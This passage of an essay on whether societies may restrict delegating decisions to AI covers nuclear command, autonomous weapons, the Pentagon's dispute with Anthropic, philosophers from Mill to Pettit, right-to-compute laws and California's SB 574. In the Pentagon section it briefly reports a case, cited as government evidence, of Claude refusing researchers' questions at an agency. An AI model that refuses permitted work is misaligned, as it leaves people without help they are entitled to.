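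Competition puts more pressure on some decisions than on others, though. Wealthy democracies have kept jury trials and long appeals for generations despite the expense, and no country has been conquered because its courts were slow. Parliaments seldom compete on speed. The view that limits are only a stopgap is therefore most convincing for armies and for firms in open markets, where a slow decision can be fatal. Courts and legislatures would face more indirect pressure if states with automated governments became much richer or stronger over several decades. That could happen, but other countries would have more time to respond.

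### Cloning and the gun in Japan

People often cite human reproductive cloning as a technology the world has declined to use. Many countries banned it after scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and the UN General Assembly condemned it in a non-binding declaration in 2005. Nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby, even though Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. The ban has held, but a country would gain very little by defecting, since a cloned child takes as long to raise as any other and is no more useful to an army or an employer. The temptation to defect is much stronger in the insurers' game.

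Tokugawa Japan looks like a harder test, because guns win battles. Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and Japanese armies were soon using them by the thousand. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) describes how Japan's rulers restricted gunmaking after unifying the country in the early seventeenth century, and how warriors went back to the sword. Historians have since questioned whether Japan gave up the gun at all. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) describes villagers who kept guns to protect their crops from animals. Regional lords also kept guns in their arsenals.

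Japan largely gave up war, and with it the incentive to build better guns. For two centuries no domestic army or foreign invader seriously threatened its rulers, so they could neglect military technology at little risk. After American warships arrived in 1853, the government and the lords hurried to acquire modern weapons. This fits Dafoe's argument well, although two centuries is a long time for a temporary arrangement.

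### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, China and the United States affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither country gives up much by keeping that control. A state with missiles on submarines can retaliate even after an attack has destroyed its other forces, so it has little need of a machine that launches within seconds. If such a machine launched on a false alarm, it would be a disaster for both sides. Restraint is therefore in both countries' interests, which may explain why the two rivals could agree on it without inspections or penalties.

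The affirmation covers only the decision to use the weapons. An AI system could still interpret the radar signals and rank the president's options, and a president with perhaps ten minutes to respond would have little other information to rely on. France and the United Kingdom have a broader policy of human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", which comes closer to protecting real as well as formal authority.

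*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026) quotes the commander of US nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI was now "integral" to the command's mission because it helps analyse vast streams of data. Daryl Kimball, the association's director, warned that the speed AI adds could endanger human oversight of both the key decisions and the plans behind them.

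In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a resolution that demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems and urged nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines confirming it. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it: the United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Israel and North Korea. Three of these had already endorsed human control in their own statements.

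The American objection seems to be partly about who makes the rules. The United States also opposed a companion resolution on military AI, having supported a similar one in 2024. It said the text risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control of the technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). In February 2026, when the Assembly approved a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, an American diplomat said her country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" (AP, 2026). The principle itself has continued to gain support. In October, India told a UN debate that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons (News India Times, 2026, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*).

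### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are much closer to the insurers' dilemma. The person who activates one may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). But an army that insisted on approving each strike would give up an advantage. In Ukraine, for example, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, which may make a drone useless unless it can complete an attack without a human command.

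The laws of war already require an army using autonomous weapons to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. Many states want a further treaty with specific bans. They have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 parties. In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN committee resolution calling for negotiations, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

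The Convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. A group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The experts had agreed on some possible elements before the conference. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The Convention works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement, as reported in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible.

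Willing states could negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons elsewhere, as they did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. More than 160 countries joined that treaty, but Russia, China and the United States did not. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia. They had come to believe that observing a ban Russia had not accepted put them at a disadvantage. An autonomous weapons treaty without the main military powers could still discourage exports and strengthen the norm among its members, but members that bordered a heavily armed non-member would face the same pressure to leave.

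### When a government punishes restraint

A firm that limits its own technology may also face objections from a powerful customer. Anthropic refused to drop restrictions on the US Defense Department's use of Claude because it feared its products could be used for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred contractors from using its products in work for the department.

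This reverses the regulator's role in the example, because the penalty falls on restraint. Even in the third game, where delegating alone is worth only 9, a penalty of 2 on restraint would reduce its payoff from 10 to 8 and make delegation the better choice.

The department has reason to worry that a vendor that trains limits into a model gains some authority over military operations without being elected, and that people could die if a model refused an order in combat. The government's evidence included a case in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). But the department could have addressed this concern by buying another company's model. It went further by telling its contractors not to use Claude in defence work, which gives other suppliers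 a reason not to set limits of their own.

Two federal courts have reached opposite results under different statutes. In August, a judge in California ruled against the department under a statute that requires a bad motive, which the judge did not find in Anthropic's conduct. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority held that the second statute applies regardless of a supplier's motive, but the dissenting judge thought that it too required malicious intent.

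Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

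### What verification would need

Rivals who both prefer restraint still need to know whether the other side is keeping to it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous weapons programme after signing it. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors watch each other's missiles being destroyed and monitor factory gates for years. That treaty lasted three decades but collapsed after the United States accused Russia of building a banned missile.

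Inspectors cannot tell by looking at a drone whether a person has to approve its attacks, and a software update could remove that requirement overnight. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann propose checking the record of each attack instead. An army would store what the operator saw and the command she gave, and give an international body a short code computed from that record. The code reveals nothing about the attack, but any later change to the record would produce a different code. If a strike looked suspicious, inspectors could demand the record and check that it matched the code.

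Such a record could prove that someone gave a command, but not that she had enough time or information to judge the target. Inspectors would also need to know how many targets each operator handled and how often she rejected one. States would have to disclose some of this information about their most sensitive operations, and accept a penalty or retaliation if the records were missing. An insurer's regulator would need similar evidence, but it can legally require the insurer to provide it.

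Limits on developing AI are probably easier to verify than limits on using it. The largest models require data centres that consume as much electricity as a city and are visible in satellite images. A ministry needs only an internet connection to let a chatbot decide its policy, which is harder to detect.

### The 2026 pacing proposals

Two initiatives from September 2026 address competition between AI developers. In the first, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to admit evaluators whatever others did, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match this. Altman also agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, but neither company's pledge to admit evaluators obliges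 it to slow down. Coordinating the pace would be harder, partly because an agreement between competitors to hold back their products could break antitrust law unless the government permitted it.

Later that month, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. These terms do not limit the speed of development or require a government or a customer to reserve any decision for humans.

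Auditors and embedded evaluators could still help by making it more likely that someone notices when a company breaks its commitments, which increases p in the insurers' example. But the accord sets no legal penalty for a breach, so F consists of bad publicity and any business the company loses as a result. That may deter a company with little to gain, but it is much less likely to deter one that expects to win the race.

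## Whether a society may restrict its members' freedom to delegate

A binding limit on AI also restricts people who would freely choose to use it, so a government that imposes one owes them a justification. Voluntary accords avoid this problem because nobody has to sign them.

Two hypothetical rules make it easier to compare the justifications philosophers have offered. Under the voting rule, a citizen may ask an AI agent for advice but must mark the ballot herself. Under the directors rule, every firm must have human directors.

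Both rules are close to existing law. A British voter can appoint another person as a proxy, but nobody may act as proxy for more than four people. An AI vendor, by contrast, could supply agents to millions. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, allows only natural persons to be directors of a corporation. The rules for smaller business forms are looser, and the legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could already set up an American limited liability company and leave software in control of it.

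### Harm to others

Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) allows society to compel a person only to prevent harm to someone else. Others may argue or plead with her for her own good, but not force her. A government that follows Mill cannot ban delegation on the grounds that it makes people lazy or that they will regret it. His fear that people under a good despot would grow passive might justify better schools, but not fining a citizen for letting software vote for her.

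Voting, however, is not purely the voter's own affair. Mill thought people should be free in their own concerns but not "in acting for another", and that the state must watch over any power it lets one person hold over others. He was thinking mainly of husbands and fathers, but in *Considerations on Representative Government* he argued similarly that a vote is a trust, and that a voter, like a juror, may not decide however she pleases. Few people would think that a juror who had a chatbot deliberate in her place was exercising her liberty, and Mill could accept the voting rule for the same reason.

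This defence depends on what a voter's duty is. Mill's principle does not protect someone who breaches a specific public duty, such as a policeman who is drunk at work. But he thinks that, for the sake of freedom, society should tolerate "constructive injury", a diffuse harm that breaches no specific duty and hurts no identifiable person. Delegating is a breach if voters have a duty to judge for themselves, but if they need only help choose a good government, an agent that studies every manifesto might do that better than they would.

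Mill accepts that trade is a "social act", so the directors rule falls outside the area he protects absolutely. A firm without people in charge could harm its workers, customers and creditors. But his principle requires a definite risk of such harm, and compulsory insurance might address that risk while restricting freedom less. The owner also loses less than she might claim, because limited liability, which protects shareholders from a company's debts, is a legal privilege. If she can't have it without a human director, she can still run the same software in her own name and pay the debts herself.

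Mill attacked laws against Sunday amusements but accepted that a law might close most businesses for one day a week, a concession that is especially useful to defenders of limits. He reasoned that workers could not secure a day of rest individually, because if everyone worked on Sundays, they would do seven days' work for six days' wages. A bank whose directors want to study lending policies before approving them may be in a similar position if its rivals let AI set theirs. The concession does not extend to what people do with their own leisure, so it would not justify stopping someone from letting an AI system plan her holidays.

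### Coercion by agreement

The ecologist Garrett Hardin generalised this kind of argument in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). A herdsman who adds an animal to a shared pasture keeps all the profit but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so herdsmen keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin thought appeals to conscience would fail because they restrain only the conscientious. He proposed "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by a majority of the people affected. Taxes work this way, since most people would rather have everyone pay than leave payment to the generous.

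Independent political judgement may be a commons too. Suppose 10,000 people vote in a town, and forming an opinion takes each of them effort worth 20. Each voter who makes the effort keeps the council slightly more responsive, which is worth 0.01 to every voter. Someone who hands her vote to an agent saves 20 and loses 0.01, so she delegates. If everyone does the same, each saves 20 but loses 100, leaving them all 80 worse off. Mill's test has trouble with such cases because no individual has done perceptible harm.

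These invented numbers assume that an agent's vote does nothing to keep the council responsive. An agent that knew a voter's views well might keep it more responsive than she could. The voting rule also doesn't force anyone to think. If an agent can't vote for her, a nurse who works nights might stop voting, or might copy the agent's recommendations onto her ballot. The rule would still give her a chance to change her mind, and would stop a vendor from altering her vote after she had seen the recommendation. Whether that is worth some loss of turnout is an empirical question.

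Hardin's test permits both rules if a majority of those affected agree to them. For the directors rule, that majority would have to include workers and customers as well as owners. Some owners might welcome the rule, much as Schelling's hockey players were willing to wear helmets if everyone had to. But the rule would also coerce people who hadn't agreed to it, and the burden may be uneven. A large company can easily find a director, while someone running a tiny online business may have to give up an evening a week to supervise software that worked well without her.

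Governments can reduce some of these burdens. American law already lets a voter who cannot see or read the ballot choose someone to help her, and an exception to the voting rule could allow software that marks exactly the choices she dictates. Hardin was less troubled by unfairness, writing that injustice is preferable to total ruin, which is a dangerous principle if the prediction of ruin is wrong. He argued that people should give up the freedom to have as many children as they like, but birth rates later fell in most countries without such coercion. Ostrom also found that people have managed many commons by rules they made themselves. A majority that wants to restrict delegation should therefore have evidence that voluntary norms are failing.

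### Forced to be free

Another argument for limits is that some delegation destroys freedom while appearing to exercise it. Mill accepts this in one case, that of a person who sells herself into slavery. He holds that the contract should be void because she would give up all future use of her liberty in a single act. People usually respect someone's choice because it is hers and because her staying with it shows that she can at least bear it. After the sale, the fact that she remained a slave would not show this.

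A citizen who lets an agent vote for her in one election has not enslaved herself, since she can vote in person next time. Mill's exception would support a narrower rule against giving an agent a vote for life. He thought the reasoning behind the exception applied far beyond slavery, and that people should have some freedom to withdraw from almost any commitment that doesn't concern money. Applied to the directors rule, his reasoning gives no grounds for forbidding an owner from letting software run her firm, provided she can take back control.

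In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau finds a restriction on delegation in the idea of self-government itself. He looks for a form of association in which each person unites with all the others and "may still obey himself alone". His solution is for citizens to make the law together, guided by the general will, which is their will for the common good rather than the sum of their private interests. Someone who refuses to obey may be "forced to be free". Part of his point in this sinister-sounding phrase is that general laws protect each citizen from depending on any particular person.

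In *The Social Contract*, Rousseau defines sovereignty as the exercise of the general will and argues that a people can transmit its power but not its will, so it can appoint officials to carry out its laws but not to will on its behalf. His argument strongly supports the voting rule. He also worried that when citizens form factions, there are only as many votes as factions. If three vendors' agents cast most of the votes in an election, and each vendor's agents reasoned in much the same way, millions of ballots might express only three opinions.

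Rousseau has no comparable objection to a firm without human directors, because a firm is not sovereign. He allows even government administration to be delegated to agents, provided the people can dismiss them. He wanted regular assemblies to vote separately on whether to keep the form of government and whether to leave the administration to those currently in charge of it. If firms run by AI became powerful enough to make citizens depend on them, the people could pass the rule requiring human directors as an ordinary law.

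Rousseau is surprisingly willing to let someone other than the people draft the laws. His ideal lawgiver is a superior intelligence that sees all human passions without feeling any of them, but it has no right to enact the laws it writes. An AI system could fill this role if the people voted on every draft. Even then, it could acquire much of the real authority by preparing the options, which is the problem Park describes.

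Rousseau's standard also rules out elected parliaments. He wrote that the English were free only while electing their members, and became slaves once the election was over. A society that accepts representatives has already given up his full principle, so it needs another reason to treat AI agents differently. One reason to bar people from delegating their votes to AI is that voters choose and dismiss representatives by voting, so delegating the vote hands over their means of control.

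In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned that this line of thought can be used to justify coercion. He distinguished negative liberty, the area within which a person can act without others stopping her, from positive liberty, which is being one's own master. Berlin saw the appeal of positive liberty, but noticed how easily rulers can misuse it. They divide a person into a "real", rational self and a lower self with mistaken wishes, and then identify the real self with a nation or a class. Once they claim to know what the real self wants, they can coerce the person and call it her own choice.

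Supporters of the voting rule would make this mistake if they told a woman who likes her voting agent that her true self wants to deliberate. Berlin thought negative liberty may have to give way to justice or public order, but he insisted on calling this a loss of liberty. On his view, a society could adopt either rule if it admitted the loss and gained enough in return. The voting rule removes little negative liberty, since it affects one act every few years. The directors rule may govern someone's daily work, so it needs to bring a larger benefit.

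Berlin also pointed out that a liberal-minded despot could leave people a great deal of negative liberty. A citizen who valued only negative liberty would have no complaint about an AI ruler that left her alone. To object, she would need a reason to care who holds power as well as how much the ruler interferes.

### Domination by machines and by regulators

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers such a reason without relying on a truer self. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as non-domination. One party dominates a person if it can interfere in her choices arbitrarily, meaning without having to take account of her interests. A slave with a kind master may never suffer interference, but she is still unfree because she depends on his goodwill. A law that interferes with people need not dominate them if it has to follow their interests and they can contest it.

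So it matters who controls a voting agent. An agent that a voter can instruct, check and switch off does not dominate her. But if half the electorate uses agents that one company can update overnight, that company could decide an election whenever it wanted. On Pettit's account, this makes people less free even if the company never interferes. He would have good reason to support the voting rule unless the law gave citizens some effective control over the company.

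Pettit holds that only an agent can dominate, not a mere system, but a corporation can be an agent. A firm run entirely by software could therefore dominate its workers if it could cut their hours and nobody could make it explain or reverse the decision. Human directors can dominate workers in the same way, so requiring firms to have them is not enough to prevent domination. The requirement helps to the extent that it gives courts and workers someone to question and, if necessary, remove. A figurehead who signs whatever the software produces would satisfy the requirement without reducing domination.

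A regulator can also dominate citizens. To find everyone who let an AI agent decide their vote, it would have to search people's phones and read their conversations, which would give officials far more power over them than the agents had. The voting rule should therefore restrict only the act of casting a vote. Polling stations can enforce this by admitting voters one at a time, without asking what they read beforehand. The rule is harder to enforce online. In Estonia, where just over half of the votes in the 2023 parliamentary election were cast online, a voter could give an agent her login details at home. Catching her might require software that monitors her computer, so Estonia might do better to tolerate some breaches.

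Enforcing the directors rule requires less intrusion into private life, because companies already file their directors' names on public registers. Identifying directors who are only figureheads would require inspecting board papers. Pettit's theory permits this if the inspectors follow published rules and a firm can challenge them before an independent court. It would not permit a regulator to decide case by case, without giving reasons, whether directors had given their decisions enough thought.

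### Enforcing a shared morality

Some people may want limits on AI because they consider it shameful to let a machine choose a government, whether or not anyone suffers. The English judge Patrick Devlin defended laws based on this kind of moral judgment in 1959, after a government committee recommended that sex between consenting men in private should no longer be a crime. He argued that shared moral ideas hold a society together, so society may use law to protect them, just as it uses law against treason. He thought such laws required real reprobation among ordinary people, not just a majority's dislike.

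On Devlin's view, the voting rule would be legitimate if most people found a machine-cast vote intolerable. Pew found that about six in ten Americans want AI to have no role in governing, but this does not show feelings that strong. The directors rule has even less such support, since few people seem to have moral feelings about the makeup of company boards.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered Devlin in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963). He agreed that no society can survive without some shared morality, such as rules against violence, but saw no evidence that departing from conventional sexual morality threatens a society's existence. Devlin could do without evidence only by equating a society with its present morals, which would make any moral change count as the society's destruction. England and Wales partly decriminalised sex between men in 1967, and society there did not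 disintegrate.

Hart's demand for evidence applies to both rules, but it may be easier to meet for the voting rule, because voting, unlike private sex, is part of how a country governs itself. If nearly everyone left elections to agents, self-government would change directly, though people could still dispute whether the change was harmful. The directors rule needs evidence about what unstaffed firms do. Hart was also less strict than Mill about paternalism. He would sometimes let the law protect people from their own choices, because they may act on a passing impulse or without understanding the consequences. This might justify a waiting period before an owner hands over her firm, but hardly a permanent ban.

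Reasonable people also disagree about how much politics belongs in a good life. Some find that following public affairs makes them better people, while others would rather spend the time with their children. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls rejects laws that rest on the view that taking part in politics is the best way to live. He does not object to the claim that citizens must take part if they want to keep their basic liberties. The voting rule can rest on this second claim. It would then require reluctant voters to spend a few minutes in a booth to protect everyone's liberties, including their own, without requiring them to value politics.

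### The right to compute

American states have begun to legislate on both sides of this question. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) derives a right to own and use computational resources from the state constitution's protection of property and free expression. State or local restrictions on lawful use that infringe those rights must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The Act defines this as an interest of the highest order in protecting the public that less restrictive means cannot achieve. Its open-ended list of examples includes stopping fraud and harmful deepfakes but does not mention self-government.

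Barkley and Chinault argue for laws of this kind in *Right to Compute Explained*. They work at the Abundance Institute, which promotes such laws. They think people should not need permission to compute, and that governments should punish harmful conduct such as fraud instead of restricting powerful tools. They give the example of a family that needs special approval to run an AI system at home. Their view is close to Mill's presumption in favour of liberty, but Montana's Act is broader because it is not limited to people's own concerns. For example, a landlord who uses AI to choose tenants exercises power over others, which Mill thought the state should supervise.

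The voting rule would probably survive the Montana test. The Act protects only "lawful purposes", and a state that required citizens to vote in person would make it unlawful to have an agent vote for them. This leaves a gap in the Act, since a legislature could try to avoid the test by declaring a purpose unlawful. The directors rule might not count as a restriction on computing, because an owner could use as much software as she liked so long as she also appointed a director. A rule that forbade those directors to rely on AI would be much more vulnerable.

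Montana law itself requires little human control over AI. When AI controls critical infrastructure and is a substantial factor in consequential decisions, whoever deploys it must write a risk management policy, but may write it after the system is running. An earlier title of the bill mentioned shutdown capabilities, but the enacted text does not require them.

ALEC, a group that drafts legislation for conservative state lawmakers, proposes nearly the same test in its model bill, the *Right to Compute Act*. Other states have moved more slowly. In New Hampshire, one supporter had an AI tool give audio testimony to a legislative committee, and the bill was sent for further study instead of becoming law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*. An Ohio House committee approved an amended bill in June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, and South Carolina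 legislators introduced a bill. Idaho's bill failed in committee, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US*.

### California's rule for lawyers

By contrast, under California's SB 574, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, an attorney "shall not delegate the practice of law" to generative AI from January 2027. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) describes this as a ban on handing over core work "wholly", but the clause contains no wording that limits it to core work or to complete delegation. The law also does not define "delegate" or "the practice of law", as Mondaq's *California Enacts Rules Governing Lawyers' Use Of Generative AI* (2026) points out.

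The legislators' main worry was false citations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) cites a lawyer who filed a brief in which ChatGPT had invented 21 of 23 quotations, and a researcher's list of 1,641 legal decisions involving fabricated material. The Assembly passed the bill 75 to 0, according to Benesch's *California's New AI Law* (2026). Separate clauses address this worry by requiring lawyers to take reasonable steps to verify AI output and to personally verify every citation they file, whoever or whatever found it.

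If those duties are enough to prevent errors, the ban on delegation looks unnecessary. Under a test like Montana's, the ban's defenders would have to show that it protects something verification does not, such as a client's claim to a person's judgement. Mill's remark about acting for another supports them somewhat, because a client can lose his home through a lawyer's carelessness. It supports them less if the client knows that software will do the work and prefers it because it is cheaper.

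Before the bill passed, Fraser (2026) warned in *California SB 574* that the clause might forbid far more than its supporters intended. The rest of the law lets lawyers use AI under supervision, but this clause is a flat prohibition. California courts have struggled for a century to define the practice of law, which can include giving advice and drafting contracts. Read literally, the clause could stop a lawyer from having AI write a first draft for her to check, even though paralegals write such drafts every day. Fraser thought it could threaten the sale and use of AI tools that prepare work for lawyers. Mondaq reads the clause more narrowly, as allowing highly automated firms as long as lawyers make real decisions at important points and don't just approve the output automatically. That reading seems more sensible, but lawyers won't know whether it is correct until a court rules.

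The clause may most hurt people who cannot afford a lawyer at today's prices. The committee acknowledges that AI could speed up access to justice. SB 574 does not stop a tenant facing eviction from consulting a chatbot on her own, but a cheap firm that combined AI with light supervision might serve her better. If the clause keeps such firms out of the market, it protects clients who already have lawyers but leaves people like her worse off.

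The conflict with individual freedom is clearest in arbitration, where the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute. SB 574 forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part" of their decision-making to generative AI. The American Arbitration Association offers an AI arbitrator for construction disputes, trained on more than 1,500 past decisions, which can be used if both sides agree. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* concluded from an earlier version of the bill that cases arbitrated in California could not use this tool, and the wording that led to this conclusion remains in the law.

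Suppose two building companies disagree about a late delivery and both want a quick, cheap answer from a machine. Their agreement coerces nobody else, and each can afford advice. Mill's principle gives the state no good reason to stop them, and the decision is nothing like a critical social choice. But a customer who accepted arbitration by clicking through a phone company's terms may not have really chosen it. A better rule would have let informed parties opt out of human judgement and protected those who had little choice. Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) reports that SB 574's author wanted such decisions "made by people, not algorithms", and that a Quebec court annulled an award because the arbitrator had improperly delegated the decision to AI.

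### AI under a person's own control

A rule could also regulate who controls an AI system instead of whether people use one. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that AI in a democracy should spread power and strengthen individuals, and should not automate the decisions of a central authority. They are open to independent judges choosing their own AI tools, but worry about one dominant product from a large technology company spreading through the courts. A legislator with a trustworthy system under her exclusive control could draft her own bills and depend less on lobbyists, but she would lose power if party leaders used the same technology to write everyone's bills.

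This is a serious alternative to a ban, because it keeps many of the benefits and addresses the danger that worries Pettit. It also suggests how restrictions could backfire. A benefits claimant whom the law barred from using AI would be in a weaker position against an office with its own lawyers and data. Schneier and Sanders describe a programme for Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, that financially rewards vendors for using AI to quickly reject requests for "wasteful" treatment. A patient with an AI assistant might at least be able to respond in time.

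Exclusive control is hard to achieve, however, because a legislator's instructions cannot undo the vendor's training. She could compare answers from several vendors or modify an open model, but few legislators would have the time, and citizens would have even less.

Under Schneier and Sanders's principle, whether citizens should be allowed to delegate their votes to AI agents depends on whom the agents serve. An agent that followed only a citizen's instructions would strengthen her, but millions of agents from one vendor would concentrate power, and she would have little way of telling whom her agent served. A state could wait until voters can inspect and control their agents before reconsidering the voting rule. For firms, the principle supports keeping human directors, because software can strengthen a director's judgement only if there is a director. An owner who manages her own firm with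 AI could meet a requirement for a human director by naming herself.

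## Whether a society may bind its own future

A rule that citizens must cast their own votes also restricts people who are too young to have a say in it. If parliament passes the rule as an ordinary statute, the next parliament can repeal it as soon as AI voting agents become popular. If parliament could put the rule beyond repeal, it would take away part of the self-government the rule exists to protect.

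### Ulysses and the people he ties up

Precommitment means restricting one's own later options to prevent a choice one expects to regret. The social theorist Jon Elster took his model of it, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to add more ropes if he begs for release. Elster requires a change in the outside world, such as the ropes, so a firm resolution to stay on board would not have counted as binding himself. He thought a society could bind itself in a similar way by adopting a constitution or making its central bank independent.

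Elster withdrew much of this in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). The historian Jens Arup Seip had told him that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster found this too strong but closer to the truth than his own earlier view. Ulysses chose to bind only himself, whereas the framers of a constitution mostly bind their opponents and people not yet born. Constitutional limits are also weaker, since nobody outside the society enforces them.

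A party that entrenches a ban on AI lawmaking just before it loses an election is restraining its successors, so it cannot defend the ban as self-control. That does not make the ban wrong. *Ulysses Rebound*, a thesis on constitutional precommitment, rejects the assumption that a real commitment must be self-imposed. People accept some obligations they never chose, such as caring for an ageing parent. But the party would still have to explain why people who had no part in setting this particular limit should obey it.

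### Jefferson and Madison

In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, Thomas Jefferson asked whether "one generation of men has a right to bind another". He thought not, arguing that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and keep what it produces but may not use it up. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about nineteen years, and concluded that every law and constitution should expire after that time.

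Jefferson argued that the power of the living to repeal any law they dislike is not equivalent to having laws expire, because factions, bribery and unequal representation obstruct repeal. If a law expires, the people who want to keep it have to get it renewed.

Madison replied that the dead also leave improvements, and that the living who benefit from them owe a debt in return. The Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living* counts the Constitution among these improvements. Madison also feared that expiry dates on laws would unsettle property and leave periods without a government, and he thought people tacitly assent to a law when they could repeal it and don't. The argument from tacit assent is good for an ordinary statute but weaker for an article that only two thirds of a parliament can change, because a 60% majority may want to repeal it and be unable to.

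### Rules that create power

Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how government by consent can allow a constitutional convention to pre-empt the consent of later generations. Part of his answer is that constitutional rules create the power to decide as well as restrict it. Until rules settle who may vote, when elections happen and what counts as passing a law, a majority has no means of deciding anything. Inheriting such rules also spares each generation from arguing about procedure before it can deal with its own problems.

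Holmes adds that founders may restrict their immediate successors to protect later generations. For example, one generation can stop the next from selling a third generation into slavery. Mill held that nobody should be able to sell herself into slavery, and Holmes's argument extends that view to a whole people.

His argument covers some limits on AI better than others. A rule that only humans may sit in parliament helps to define whose votes make a law. A constitutional article fixing the savings ceiling for benefits at 10,000 would create no power and would only stop later majorities from raising it to 15,000. A ban on using AI to draft bills is more like the savings ceiling, because a parliament can vote on a bill that a machine wrote.

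### Citizens who disagree

In *Precommitment and Disagreement*, Waldron (1998) denies that a people adopting a constitution is like Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. Ulysses knows in advance that the Sirens' song will distort his judgement, and nobody on the ship disagrees. Citizens, however, live in what Waldron calls the "circumstances of politics". Latham-Gambi, in *The Circumstances of Politics*, explains that this means they feel the need for a common course of action but disagree about what it should be. Some citizens will see AI lawmaking as a disaster and others as a duty to the poor, and both groups may have thought carefully about it.

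Waldron imagines a woman torn between different views of religious faith. She settles on one, gives a friend the key to her theological library and asks him never to give it back. Later her doubts return and she demands the key. If the friend refuses, he is taking sides in an argument she is still having, whereas if she were drunk and wanted her car keys, he would be protecting her from a weakness. In the same way, an entrenched article lets whichever side won the first vote overrule the other after opinion has changed.

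He also points out that the crew follow a simple order, whereas judges have to interpret a constitution's vague words. If a society wrote a ban on "lawmaking by AI" into its constitution, judges would have to decide whether a minister who adopted a chatbot's bill unchanged had broken it.

In *Democracy and Disagreement*, Eisgruber (2012) draws on the political theorist Charles Beitz to reply that equal respect depends on how people are treated as well as on counting their votes equally, so a majority can fail to show it. Waldron answers that this does not help a society that disagrees about which outcomes are respectful. His answer is convincing for a dispute about benefit levels, but it assumes that citizens will keep voting. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he accepts that democratic principles might give a reason to let a people try dictatorship if they voted for it, but the vote would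 not make the dictatorship democratic.

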